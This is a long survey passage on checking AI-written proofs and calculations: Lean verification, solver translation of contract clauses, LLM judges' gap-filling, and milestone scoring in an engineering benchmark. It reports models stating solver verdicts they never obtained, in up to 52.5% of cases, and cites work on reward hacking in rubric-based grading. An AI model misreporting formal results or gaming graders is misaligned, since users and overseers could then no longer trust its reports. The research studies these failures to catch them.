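Translation is unnecessary if a model writes its proof as formulas from the start. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, tested 24 models this way on a set of tasks called ProofGrid. Most of the proofs use a logical language small enough to define in a short prompt. The problems are abstract, with no subject matter for a model to remember.

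The checker ignores small notation errors and identifies the first substantive one. This distinguishes models that can't find a proof from those that plan one well but then make a bad inference. The leading models were often the second kind.

In long proofs, the models also often used inferences that they judged invalid when given them in isolation. This is a reason to have a judge check single inferences out of context, even if the judge is the model that wrote them. Other outputs contained contradictions or reversed their verdict halfway through.

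High scores on final answers were a poor guide to how well models wrote proofs. OpenAI's o4-mini reportedly scored 99.5% on the 2025 AIME, but it scored 6% on one of ProofGrid's harder proof-writing tasks, where OpenAI's o3 scored 22%.

### A proof with every step checked

In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) defines a formal proof as a mathematical proof checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is a language for writing such proofs, and its kernel, a small program, checks them.

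The largest test of this approach so far came on 20 November 2026, when the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day, on four grounds:

- The statement is right. It comes from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts had already vetted it.
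- The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same result.
- The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared them.
- The proof is valid. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it.

Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 files of the proof compiled and that its main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. The check on axioms matters because an author could otherwise declare the theorem itself an axiom and "prove" it in one line.

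The checkers can have bugs too. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls a short spike in bugs that people found in the Lean kernel and other proof checkers earlier in the year, as AI models became good at finding them. Breitner responded by writing a checker with a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem. It was one of the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof.

To trust the result, people needed to read the statement, which was short and used definitions that experts had already checked. They didn't need to read all 17 million lines, which nobody could have done in a day.

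### The proved statement and the intended one

Statements are often harder to check than that. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a Lean blog, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at first glance but is false. The theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. The post's version uses Lean's natural numbers, which include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

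That mistake would be discovered, because a false statement has no valid proof. A statement that is true but weaker than the intended one is more dangerous, since its proof will pass every check. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. According to Xena, about 38 of the 290 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper announces a proof of a 1960 conjecture, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. A reader who knew only that the Lean code compiles could easily assume that Lean had checked the proof of the conjecture.

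The meaning of a formal statement can also depend on many new definitions, about 5,600 lines of them in a recent formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups (the basic building blocks of symmetry). The post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate of these definitions.

In software, the statement to prove is usually a property of a program. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs show 239 test programs finish normally, without crashing or misusing memory. The proofs apply only to inputs smaller than 64 MB and to a mathematical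 model of one type of processor running Linux.

That is a strong result, because ordinary testing can only try some of the possible inputs. But it doesn't cover a 65 MB file, and it doesn't establish that the output is right, since an image decoder that turned every picture upside down could satisfy the same property. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing what to prove and under which assumptions. Tolmach and Klaus work for a verification company, so they have an interest in saying this, but the examples from mathematics support them.

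### Assumptions that nobody stated

Translating a step also means deciding which unstated assumptions to allow. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) studied this with real confidentiality agreements, asking whether a clause entails a conclusion, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral").

One clause lets the recipient use confidential information solely for the purpose for which the other party disclosed it. Strictly, this doesn't imply that the recipient may use the information only for purposes stated in the agreement, because the agreement might not state the purpose of the disclosure. Most readers would probably make that inference anyway. When the researchers relabelled an existing dataset by this strict standard, 89 examples became neutral and only 18 stopped being neutral.

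Five models then classified the examples directly and also translated them into formulas for Z3 to decide. The table gives two kinds of error as shares of all examples.

| Model | Neutral called entailed: model alone | With Z3 | Entailed called neutral: model alone | With Z3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20.3% | 3.9% | 2.5% | 5.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12.1% | 1.1% | 9.8% | 21.5% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 17.4% | 8.2% | 6.5% | 18.1% |
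| Qwen2.5-72B | 25.9% | 12.6% | 1.3% | 14.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.4% | 11.3% | 4.2% | 27.3% |

Without the Z3 solver, the models tended to assume whatever the conclusion required. With it, they accepted far fewer unsupported conclusions but withheld more supported ones. Only Claude was more accurate overall with Z3 than without it (74.5% compared with 63.1%). Some of the other models lost accuracy because their code wouldn't run. After three rounds of repairs, 28.7% of Llama's translations were still unusable, while all of Claude's worked.

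The strict labels are open to argument. Two annotators agreed on 81% of them, and most of their disagreements were about whether a conclusion was entailed or neutral.

Using a solver doesn't stop the models from adding assumptions, because they can add them during translation, and the solver then treats them as facts. One clause required only that either party return materials on request, but the formulas for it included permissions and continuing obligations that weren't in the clause.

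The researchers also told the models to reach a verdict by running the solver on the formulas, then ran the solver themselves. The models' verdicts differed from the solver's in 15.3% of cases for gpt-oss-120B and 52.5% for Qwen, or 28.6% for Qwen when invalid code is excluded. These models had reported a formal result without doing the reasoning. Anyone who relies on a solver's verdict should therefore get it directly from the solver rather than from a model's report.

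### What "safe" means for the rod

Line 5 of the rod chain was undecided because no formula defined "safe". If the translator adds a definition, the result depends on that definition and on the premises available to the solver.

| Definition of "safe" | Premises for line 5 | Result at 3 kN | Result at 10 kN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stress is below yield | Line 4 | Follows | Follows |
| Stress is below yield and load is below the buckling load | Line 4 | Undecided | Undecided |
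| Stress is below yield and load is below the buckling load | The whole problem and Euler's formula | Follows | Ruled out |

With the first definition, the solver accepts a false conclusion at 10 kN. Its logic is correct, since the stress is below yield, but it proves a weaker statement than the engineer needs. The result also looks more trustworthy than the original chain because a formal check now supports it.

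If the definition includes buckling and line 4 is the only premise, the solver finds the unsupported step at both loads. If the solver can use the whole problem as premises, it correctly rejects the rod at 10 kN but accepts the reasoning at 3 kN, even though that reasoning left out buckling. Using only line 4 is therefore better for checking the argument, while using the whole problem is better for checking the conclusion.

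Only someone who has already thought of buckling can write the fuller definition. If the model that wrote the stress-only chain also translates it, it may well leave buckling out of the translation too. But an expert can write the definition once and reuse it for every rod.

Wang and colleagues propose another way to involve an expert, which they leave for future work. When the solver returns "neutral", it could search for the smallest set of extra assumptions that would change the verdict, and a lawyer would decide whether to accept them. For the rod, the missing assumption would be "a rod that does not yield is safe". An engineer would be much more likely to object to that sentence on its own than to notice that it was missing from a page of correct arithmetic.

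### How much engineering fits into formulas

Much of an engineering calculation should be easy to formalise. A solver can check the rod's arithmetic, the comparison of 10 kN with 3.88 kN, and the condition that the rod must be slender for Euler's formula to apply. Whoever formalises the calculation can either assume Euler's formula as a premise or derive it from the theory of bending. Deriving it takes more work but makes its conditions explicit.

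Much less is known about how reliably language models can translate such calculations. The error rates above come from puzzles and contracts, which contain few numbers and no physical laws. A calculation has less ambiguous wording than a contract, but it also involves rounding, units and approximations, so the error rate for translating it could be higher or lower.

Hales's list of theorems that mathematicians have formalised includes a result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which physicists use to describe fluid flow. A formal proof shows what follows from the equations, but only measurement can show how well they describe a particular fluid. Similarly, a solver can prove that a pinned steel rod of these dimensions buckles at 3.88 kN, but somebody has to inspect the joints to find out whether the ends are pinned.

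## Missing steps and unsupported premises

Technical writers routinely leave out steps that a formal proof would have to include, so anyone who checks their work has to decide which gaps matter.

The rod problem can illustrate three kinds of gap, or leap, which differ in what is missing:

- A routine step that any competent reader can supply. The model goes straight from the load and the diameter to a stress of 31.8 MPa without writing down the area.
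- A necessary step whose truth isn't obvious. The model uses Euler's formula to get a buckling load of 3.88 kN but never shows that the rod is slender enough for the formula. This rod is, but the 200 mm rod considered earlier isn't.
- A premise with no support in the problem. The model calculates as if a brace held the rod at mid-length, gets a buckling load of 15.5 kN, and passes the rod at 10 kN. The arithmetic is right, but the problem doesn't mention a brace.

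The same written line can belong to any of these groups. *ReasFlow* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of language models that writes papers in applied mathematics, and gives the example of averaging n noisy estimates, each with a variance of at most σ². If the errors are independent, the variance of the average is at most σ²/n. Without independence, the guaranteed bound is only σ², which is 100 times larger for 100 estimates.

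Suppose a model gives the variance of a mean as σ²/n without comment. If the problem states that the errors are independent, the model has skipped a routine step. If independence follows from the problem but needs to be proved, the model's reasoning should include the proof. If nothing in the problem suggests independence, the model has made up a premise. He et al. found that models use results that require independence where it fails, and also overlook independence where it holds.

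### The reader and the purpose

*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* counts a gap as an error only if the argument depends on the missing step and a competent reader couldn't fill it in. Both conditions depend on the situation. A structural engineer can supply the area of a circle but may know nothing about the independence of errors in a distributed algorithm. The paper also notes that an error nobody would mind in a proof sketch could cause a severe accident in production.

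He and colleagues use two standards within one system. Their rule for grading proofs separates trivial skips, suspicious skips and explicit errors, and deducts points for faults. The "suspicious" category is useful because a marker often can't tell whether a skipped step is true. But the categories don't make markers agree. Three models scored the same proof report from the system 93, 45 and 100 out of 100, although those totals also cover formatting, notation and the strength of the result.

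The system's internal verifier is much stricter. It fails a proof for any fault, including a single step without explicit justification, and sends it back to the proving model with a list of issues. This makes sense at that stage because a false alarm only leads to another revision, while one missing inequality could invalidate a paper. The same rule would be useless for marking finished work because almost everything would fail. A figure such as the 85% of solutions in which IneqMath's judge found logical gaps therefore depends heavily on what the judge counts as a gap.

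Marking steps one at a time can miss even a large gap. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* rechecked the 42 Hard2Verify solutions in which expert annotators had approved every step, and found that five were invalid. One left out half of the proof, an upper bound that takes up a full page in the official solution, so the annotators had no step to mark wrong. Another relied on a theorem that doesn't exist.

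### Replacing a step and deleting steps

In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) tested judges on both broken and missing steps, using the same solutions. They took 450 solutions from PRM800K, the set of human-labelled mathematics solutions described earlier, and used only those in which the labellers had approved every step. The median solution had 13 steps.

A model created the broken steps by rewriting one step from the middle of each solution so that it still looked plausible but no longer followed. Some rewrites changed an operation, such as subtracting 19x instead of adding it. Others changed numbers, such as replacing "5! = 120" with "4! = 24". Because "4! = 24" is true, a judge can reject it only by comparing it with the steps before it.

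In one task, the judges saw the solution up to the rewritten step and decided whether that step followed. In the other, they saw the whole solution and had to find the fault. Mittal and Arike repeated both tasks with the original solutions to measure false alarms.

| Judge | Replaced steps caught | Sound steps flagged | Faulty solutions flagged | Fault placed exactly | Intact solutions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
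| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 89.3% | 57.6% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 88.4% | 55.8% | 49.3% |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 94.2% | 68.0% | 40.4% |

DeepSeek-V3.1 caught the most replaced steps, but it also flagged nearly 30% of the sound ones. OpenAI's o4-mini caught almost as many and raised about a third as many false alarms. When the judges read whole solutions, they flagged 40% to 55% of the intact ones, so a flag was fairly weak evidence of a fault. Some of those flags may be correct, since the human labellers could have missed real faults, but they are unlikely to have missed faults in half of the solutions they approved.

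When the judges misplaced the fault, they tended to place it too early. In 76% to 81% of the faulty solutions they flagged, the step they chose was within two steps of the fault. That is accurate enough for a person who will reread that part of the solution, but not for a training program that penalizes the exact step.

The faulty steps that o4-mini caught contained more mathematical symbols, on average, than those it accepted. If this holds in engineering, a judge would be more likely to catch a wrong number in Euler's formula than a wrong sentence about how the rod's ends behave.

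In the other half of the study, Mittal and Arike deleted 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of each solution's middle steps at random and asked the judges to score its completeness from 0 to 4. A 13-step solution has eight middle steps, so the 70% version is missing six of them and has seven steps left.

| Middle steps deleted | Reference score | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.47 | 3.82 | 3.90 | 3.75 |
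| 30% | 3.06 | 3.74 | 3.86 | 3.63 |
| 50% | 2.44 | 3.39 | 3.67 | 3.26 |
| 70% | 2.17 | 2.95 | 3.29 | 2.91 |

The judges still gave scores of about 3 out of 4 when 70% of the middle steps were deleted. Their scores did fall by 0.6 to 0.9 points between the lightest and heaviest deletions, but the reference score fell by 1.3. The judges were also poor at identifying which solutions had lost the most. Even at 70% deletion, the rank correlation between their scores and the reference was only 0.33 for GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, and 0.15 for DeepSeek-V3.1.

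GPT-4.1, which was also one of the judges, produced the reference scores with access to the original solution and a list of the deleted steps. Mittal and Arike argue that it didn't strongly favour its own judgments, because o4-mini's average was closer to the reference than GPT-4.1's at every level. This eases the concern about favouritism, but no person checked whether the reference scores were right.

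Random deletion also doesn't distinguish a line of routine algebra from the central idea of a proof. A shortened solution that gets a 3 from a judge may deserve it, if a good reader could still follow the solution. The results are therefore better evidence that judges can't rank solutions by completeness than that their scores are too high by any particular amount.

### Premises that a model can use

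A made-up premise is harder to notice when it helps answer the question. Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, added unsupported premises to school word problems and compared usable premises, which supply a number the model can calculate with, with inert ones, which don't. For the rod, "a brace holds the rod at mid-length" would be usable, and "the rod is painted blue" would be inert.

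In one problem, Jones has 14 items and the task is to find a total in dollars, but there is no price. When a statement that Jones was born in Ohio was added, the model replied that it had no financial information and couldn't determine the total. When the added statement was instead that Jones sells each item for $3, the model multiplied 14 by 3 and answered $42.

Madiraju tested four models on 150 problems per condition. The models objected that the question was unanswerable 8 to 30 percentage points less often when the premise was usable than when it was inert, and gave an answer 9 to 37 points more often. The largest model, Gemma-4-26B, objected to 91% of the questions with an inert premise about someone in the problem and 79% of those with a usable one.

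Madiraju acknowledges that this doesn't show the models failed a check. Nobody told them to reject premises that appeared only in the question, and in ordinary conversation it is reasonable to accept what the questioner states. The question about Ohio also remains unanswerable even if the model accepts the premise. Accepting premises becomes risky when they come from a search result or another model, which shouldn't determine the terms of the problem. On questions about a text, models sometimes even wrote that the made-up fact was in the passage.

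Madiraju also deleted or corrupted one intermediate value in a partly finished solution and had the smallest Gemma model complete it. When the change came late in the solution, the model reached the right answer 98% of the time if the value was missing but only 35% of the time if it was wrong. Across all positions, it questioned the wrong value in 34% of cases. So a model may well work out a second moment of area that is missing from a rod calculation, but may use the wrong figure of 15,708 mm⁴ if the calculation contains it.

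The same four models then judged whether the answer followed in worked solutions that were intact, lacked a required step, or contained an invented fact.

| Judge | Intact solutions flagged | Solutions with a deleted step flagged | Solutions with an invented fact flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E2B | 3.3% | 22.0% | 21.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0% | 8.0% | 7.3% |
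| Gemma-4-26B | 2.0% | 4.7% | 29.3% |

The judges passed 78% to 99% of the solutions with a deleted step. Madiraju had predicted they would be more lenient towards invented facts than towards gaps, but the smaller models treated the two alike and the largest was more lenient towards gaps. A likely reason is that a judge can compare an invented fact with the problem, but has to reconstruct the derivation to detect a missing step.

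The judges had to decide whether the answer followed, not whether the solution showed every step, so they could legitimately pass a solution if the missing step was easy to infer, as many are in school arithmetic. The study also included no solutions with known errors, so we can't tell whether the judges missed the gaps or were generally reluctant to reject solutions. Qwen2.5-3B replied with the single word "VALID" in 148 of 150 cases, which suggests that it wasn't judging at all.

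These models are also small by current standards. The largest has 26 billion parameters and ran in compressed form. Sun and colleagues' tests, described earlier, suggest that stronger judges overlook deleted steps too, so size is probably only part of the explanation.

### How a judge fills the gap

Readers who know a subject well often fill in a missing step without noticing, and language models may do the same. In *LogicGraph*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this gap-filling bias. They wrote logic puzzles that each had several valid proofs, and compared language-model judges with a theorem prover that checked translations of the steps.

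One puzzle includes a rule that the conditions "Operational" and "Dispensers" together imply "Controlled". The model QwQ-32B established the two conditions and concluded "Controlled" without citing the rule. The judges accepted the step, but the prover rejected it because the two conditions don't imply the conclusion without the rule.

This example is less serious than Wu and colleagues suggest. The puzzle stated the rule, so the solution's main fault was not citing it, and a lenient marker could reasonably pass it. The danger is that a judge might also supply a rule that the problem doesn't contain. For example, a judge might accept "the rod does not yield, so it is safe" on the assumption that somebody has checked buckling, even though the solution is missing that step.

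The judges could also be too strict. In the same puzzle, another model correctly inferred that there is no infection from three statements: at least one of two things is true, the first rules out infection, and so does the second. The prover confirmed the step, but DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, acting as a judge, rejected it. So making judges stricter wouldn't solve the problem.

Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026) provide more direct evidence of gap-filling in *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*. They made false versions of 4,618 definitions from an international standard, deleting a phrase from 2,678 and substituting related but wrong words in the other 1,940. They then asked models whether each definition was correct.

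One definition describes standby redundancy as the use of spare elements that stay inoperative until a failure occurs in a primary element. GPT-5.2 accepted a shortened version that omitted "in a primary element", but its explanation restored the missing detail by describing the spare taking over when the primary element fails. Claude Opus 4.6 did the same with demand paging, which moves data into a computer's main memory only when a program needs it. The shortened definition didn't mention where the data goes, but the model's explanation included "main memory".

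These are individual cases, and the overall figures are harder to interpret.

| Model | Correct definitions rejected | Shortened definitions rejected | Definitions with wrong words rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25.4% | 48.4% | 83.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.2% | 91.6% | 98.3% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 66.8% | 93.9% | 99.0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 67.1% | 87.2% | 96.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.8% | 89.6% | 95.5% |
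| GPT-5.2 without reasoning | 83.7% | 94.4% | 98.7% |

All six models caught wrong words more often than missing ones. Five of them seem very good at spotting a missing phrase until one looks at the correct definitions, most of which they also rejected. GPT-5.2 without reasoning rejected 94% of the shortened definitions and 84% of the correct ones, so its verdict carried little information. Opus 4.6 missed about half of the deletions but separated correct definitions from shortened ones about twice as well, with a difference of 23 points instead of 11. (The comparison is approximate because the correct set also includes the originals of the definitions with wrong words.)

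Ejaz and colleagues suggest that reasoning can make gap-filling worse, but the 78 cases they found are weak evidence of this. In each case, both reasoning models accepted a false definition that at least one of the four other models rejected. Those four models also rejected most of the correct definitions, so at least one of them would probably have rejected almost any definition.

In a sample of 50 false definitions that Opus 4.6 accepted, its explanation identified or engaged with the flaw in 62% of cases. The model often identified that something was missing but accepted the definition as good enough. These errors concern the standard for acceptance, and clearer instructions might help more with them than with gaps that the model did not detect.

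A similar pattern appears when models mark answers against a list of criteria. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined cases where a marking model gave credit for a criterion that three other judges considered unmet. In 34.6% of these cases, the marking model had treated something implicit as if the answer had stated it. In another 36.0%, the answer met only part of a multi-part criterion. GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many undeserved credits as gpt-oss-120B, but each kind of mistake made up nearly the same share of both models' undeserved credits.

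### Remedies that researchers have tested

Telling a model to check the premises first can make it perform worse. Madiraju had the smallest Gemma model label each question "answer", "ask" or "reject" before responding. Its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 60.8% to 39.2%, and the share of contradictory questions it correctly labelled "reject" fell from 30% to 5%. This was one prompt on one small model, so it doesn't show that such instructions always fail, but anyone adding one should measure its effect on sound problems as well as faulty ones.

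Another approach is to have a theorem prover decide instead of the judge, as Wu and colleagues did. The prover can't add a rule that isn't in its input. With the best translator, this method agreed with human annotators on 98.8% of steps, compared with 77% to 87% for three judges that also had reference solutions.

That advantage would probably be smaller elsewhere. Wu and colleagues generated their puzzles from formulas, so the sentences are unusually easy to turn back into formulas, and the translator was given examples. The annotators were also co-authors who assessed strict logical validity, the same standard a prover applies.

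*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* keeps the judge but splits its work between two models. In its method, OSVerify, one model searches for possible errors and the other examines each suspected error separately. The first model searches the whole solution, then each half, then each quarter, always with the full text available. The second classifies each suspected error 16 times as substantial, minor or not real. The method rejects the solution if enough of the 16 verdicts on any one suspected error are "substantial".

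This division of work suits missing steps, because the search can flag possible gaps liberally while the second model checks whether they matter. The researchers compared the method with a vote among 16 ordinary verdicts, allowing each method to reject at most 5% of sound solutions. With gpt-oss-120B as the judge, the share of faulty solutions rejected rose from 38% with the vote to 70% with the method on problems from the Putnam university competition, from 69% to 85% on Hard2Verify, and from 36% to 58% on First Proof's research problems.

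Those figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the rejection threshold using the same solutions they tested. When they set the threshold using 100 other sound Putnam solutions, the method still rejected 45 of 58 faulty solutions and only 2 of 50 sound ones. But the sound Putnam solutions were official ones, while the faulty ones all came from models, so differences in style may have helped the method tell them apart. The results also cover errors of every kind, so they don't show how well the method finds gaps in particular.

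With stronger models, the same method found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI mathematics papers it checked. Human experts confirmed the mistakes, and the papers' main conclusions still held after corrections.

When the searching model focuses on a half or a quarter of the solution, its instructions turn off the category for incomplete work, since any fragment would look incomplete. The model can therefore report that half of the proof is missing only when it reviews the solution as a whole.

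## Comparing a solution with a reference derivation

A judge that looks for missing steps has to work out for itself what the solution should contain. A reference derivation, which is a worked solution known to be correct, settles that in advance. A checker can then look in the model's solution for the reference's milestones, the intermediate quantities that the reference derivation computes and the question does not give. The share of milestones that the solution reaches is its milestone coverage:

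m = milestones reached / milestones in the reference derivation

For the steel rod, a full reference derivation would have four milestones: the area, the stress, the second moment of area and the buckling load. The table compares four solutions at 3 kN, all of which correctly conclude that the rod is safe.

| Solution | Milestones reached | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Checks stress only | Area, stress | 2/4 |
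| Checks stress and buckling, but with the polar second moment of area | Area, stress | 2/4 |
| Checks stress and buckling correctly | All four | 4/4 |
| Checks buckling correctly, and compares the load with the yield load of 78.5 kN instead of calculating the stress | Area, second moment, buckling load | 3/4 |

Final-answer grading passes all four solutions. Coverage grading detects the missing buckling check even at 3 kN, which most of the checks in earlier sections could not do. But it also deducts a quarter of the marks from the last solution, which is as sound as the third.

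### How a template produces a problem and its milestones

*EngChain* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to 90 types of engineering problem. The October 2026 version, renamed *EngTrace*, has 150 types and a different scoring method.

Each type of problem is a template, a short program that samples realistic values, calculates the result, and writes a question and a worked solution. The program keeps related properties together, so a problem about a particular aluminium alloy uses that alloy's stiffness. A template for the rod would sample a diameter, a length, a metal and a load, then calculate the four milestones and the verdict from them. Every new set of numbers has its own milestones, and a model can't have memorised the answer. EngTrace uses 15 problems from each template, or 2,250 in total, spread evenly over chemical, civil, electrical, industrial and mechanical engineering.

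A mistake in a template affects every problem it generates, so templates need checking before use. Code inside each template rejects implausible values. In the first version, a language model also read each template with three sample problems and scored it from 1 to 5 for physical plausibility, mathematical correctness and clarity. Any template with a score below 4 went to a person, as 5 of the 90 did.

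Fifteen domain experts, three for each branch of engineering, certified EngTrace's templates. In the first round, they agreed 89% of the time on whether to approve a template. Gull and colleagues also gave them 20 templates with planted defects, such as a metres-to-millimetres conversion that multiplied by 100 instead of 1,000, or a soil calculation that added the water pressure instead of subtracting it.

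These checks can miss constraints that their writers leave out. One example from the first version checks that a calculated stress doesn't exceed the material's yield strength. The rod at 10 kN would pass that check even though it buckles. A template that asked only for the stress in a compressed rod could therefore describe a rod that can't carry its load, and a reference derivation that omitted buckling would give full coverage to a chain that calculated only the stress.

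### One answer through every check

One EngTrace problem asks for the viscosity of sulfur hexafluoride gas at 430 K. The question gives the formula

μ = 2.6693 × 10⁻⁶ × √(MT) / (σ²Ω)

where M is the molar mass (146.06 g/mol), T is the temperature, σ is the diameter of the molecule (5.128 ångströms), and Ω is a factor for how the molecules collide (1.1895). The correct answer is 2.139 × 10⁻⁵ Pa·s. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-2507 answered 6.762 × 10⁻⁵.

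The final-answer check accepts a number that is very close to the reference or off by one in the last printed digit, and it allows for a change of units. Gull and colleagues fitted the tolerance to experts' marks, which gave 0.15% on one half of the marked solutions and 0.20% on the other. The model's answer is 216% too high, so it scores zero.

Next, a program searches the whole solution for the seven milestones, in any order. It accepts a value within 0.5% of the reference, again allowing for a change of units. It found only one, the product MT. The reference has 62,805.8, but the model converted grams to kilograms and wrote 62.8058.

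A judge then rules on the six milestones that the program did not find. The judge is MiMo-V2.5-Pro, which Gull and colleagues chose because it isn't related to any of the models under test. It ruled that the solution had reached two of them, σ² and the denominator, and that two were missing, the numerator and the viscosity itself. It ruled the other two unnecessary, since they serve only to look up Ω, which the question already gives. Only milestones that the solution reached earn credit, so

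m = (1 + 2) / 7 = 0.43

Leaving out the two unnecessary milestones would raise this to 3/5, or 0.60. Gull and colleagues did not give credit for milestones marked "not needed" because the judge sometimes gave that label to false values. They multiplied 88 milestone values by 1.37, so that no solution could really contain them, and had the judge rule on the results. It marked none of them "reached" but marked 22 "not needed", so counting both labels would have given credit for those 22.

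Another program recomputes every calculation it can parse and flags any result that isn't a correct rounding of the true value. It flagged one line, in which the model divided 2.1155 × 10⁻⁵ by 3.128 × 10⁻¹⁹ and wrote 6.762 × 10⁻⁵. The true quotient is about 6.763 × 10¹³.

A reader can also find the cause in the printed numbers. The constant in the formula works only with grams and ångströms, but the model had converted to kilograms and metres. Those units give an absurd viscosity, and the model wrote down a believable power of ten instead. The mistake began several steps before the flagged line, where it becomes visible.

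Finally, the judge reads the steps that the arithmetic program did not flag and labels each one it considers faulty. Unlike many of the judges described earlier, it is given the reference derivation. In *No Free Labels* (2025), Krumdick and colleagues argue that a judge needs a correct reference to mark reliably.

### Results for eleven models

Gull and colleagues tested eleven models, most of them small or inexpensive versions, and the table shows seven of them. The answer score gives half marks for partly correct answers. The last column counts only milestones that the matching program found without the judge.

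| Model | Answer score | Milestone coverage, all solutions | Wrong answers examined | Milestones found in those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 98.8% | 89.9% | 12 | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.7% | 92.2% | 20 | 85% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 96.9% | 89.2% | 61 | 64% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 94.2% | 88.4% | 116 | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 91.7% | 88.1% | 174 | 52% |
| Qwen3-235B-2507 | 89.9% | 89.2% | 173 | 59% |
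| gpt-oss-20b | 80.8% | 81.2% | 335 | 46% |

The leading models get nearly every final answer right, so the benchmark can no longer distinguish them by final answers alone. Larger models score about the same. GPT-5.4, allowed to reason before answering, scored 99.7% when tested on a fifth of the problems.

The wrong answers from the four weakest models still contained 46% to 59% of the milestones. Some matches could be coincidences, so the researchers also searched the same solutions for the milestones of a different problem from the same template, and found 10% to 18% of them. Most of the matches are therefore not coincidences, and a typical wrong answer follows the reference part of the way before it goes wrong. An engineer who wants to repair a solution can use the first missing milestone as a hint about where to start reading.

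The arithmetic program flagged a calculation in up to 23.2% of a model's correct answers. Experts read 189 flags, from both correct and incorrect answers, and confirmed 171 as real errors.

But most of the slips are probably tiny. In a separate study with expert labels, the program found 43% of the faulty steps inside correct answers when it required exact rounding, and 11% when it ignored errors smaller than 0.1%. Slips that small rarely matter in engineering, though the printed working doesn't exactly match the calculation that produced the answer. When GPT-5.4 reasoned before answering, most of them disappeared, and the share of its correct answers with a flag fell from 11.7% to 2.7%.

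To find out what causes wrong answers, Gull and colleagues had three experts in the relevant branch of engineering read each of 137 wrong answers from four models. The experts asked six questions in a fixed order, starting with the most basic kinds of error, and stopped at the first "yes". They could therefore attribute an error to the arithmetic only if the set-up, formula, units and signs were all correct.

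| Cause of the wrong answer | Share of all readings | Easy problems | Advanced problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 64% | 88% | 57% |
| Wrong formula or principle | 18% | 3% | 28% |
| Wrong set-up or assumption, including an ignored constraint | 9% | 3% | 7% |
| Wrong sign or direction | 3% | 0% | 4% |
| Invented value or equation | 2% | 3% | 0% |
| Wrong unit | under 1% | 0% | 1% |
| No error in the answer | 5% | 4% | 4% |

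The first version of the benchmark reached the opposite conclusion. GPT-4o classified the faulty steps of Gemini 2.5 Pro and attributed 59% to a wrong concept and 14% to calculation. The two results concern different models, and the first counts steps while the newer one counts answers. The newer result deserves more weight because people classified the errors and agreed closely with one another. Even so, the problems state most of what a solver needs, and sometimes include the formula, as in the viscosity question. Choosing the right principle would be harder in a real design, where nobody has written the question yet. The growing share of wrong formulas on advanced problems supports this.

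### Correct solutions that lose credit

A model may solve a problem differently from the reference derivation. One EngTrace question gives the velocity of a fluid, with u = −xy and v = x² − 2y², and asks for the vorticity (a measure of local rotation) at x = 1.3 and y = 1.1. Vorticity is the rate at which v changes with x minus the rate at which u changes with y. In the reference derivation, these rates are 2.6 and −1.3 at that point, and subtracting them gives 3.9. A model instead derived the general formula 2x + x = 3x first, then calculated 3 × 1.3 = 3.9.

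The model's method is shorter and more general, but it never produces 2.6 or −1.3, so the solution gets 1/3. Leaving out these two unnecessary milestones raises the score to 1/1.

This problem invalidated the scoring in the first version, which compared whole steps and counted a step only if its wording resembled the reference and its number was within 2%. The best model scored 19% on reasoning, although the models got 52% to 63% of the answers right. The low scores mostly measured how far the solutions differed from the reference, since GPT-4o classified 74% of 4,118 mismatched steps as valid alternatives. Gull and colleagues had first presented the scores as proof that models are often right for the wrong reasons.

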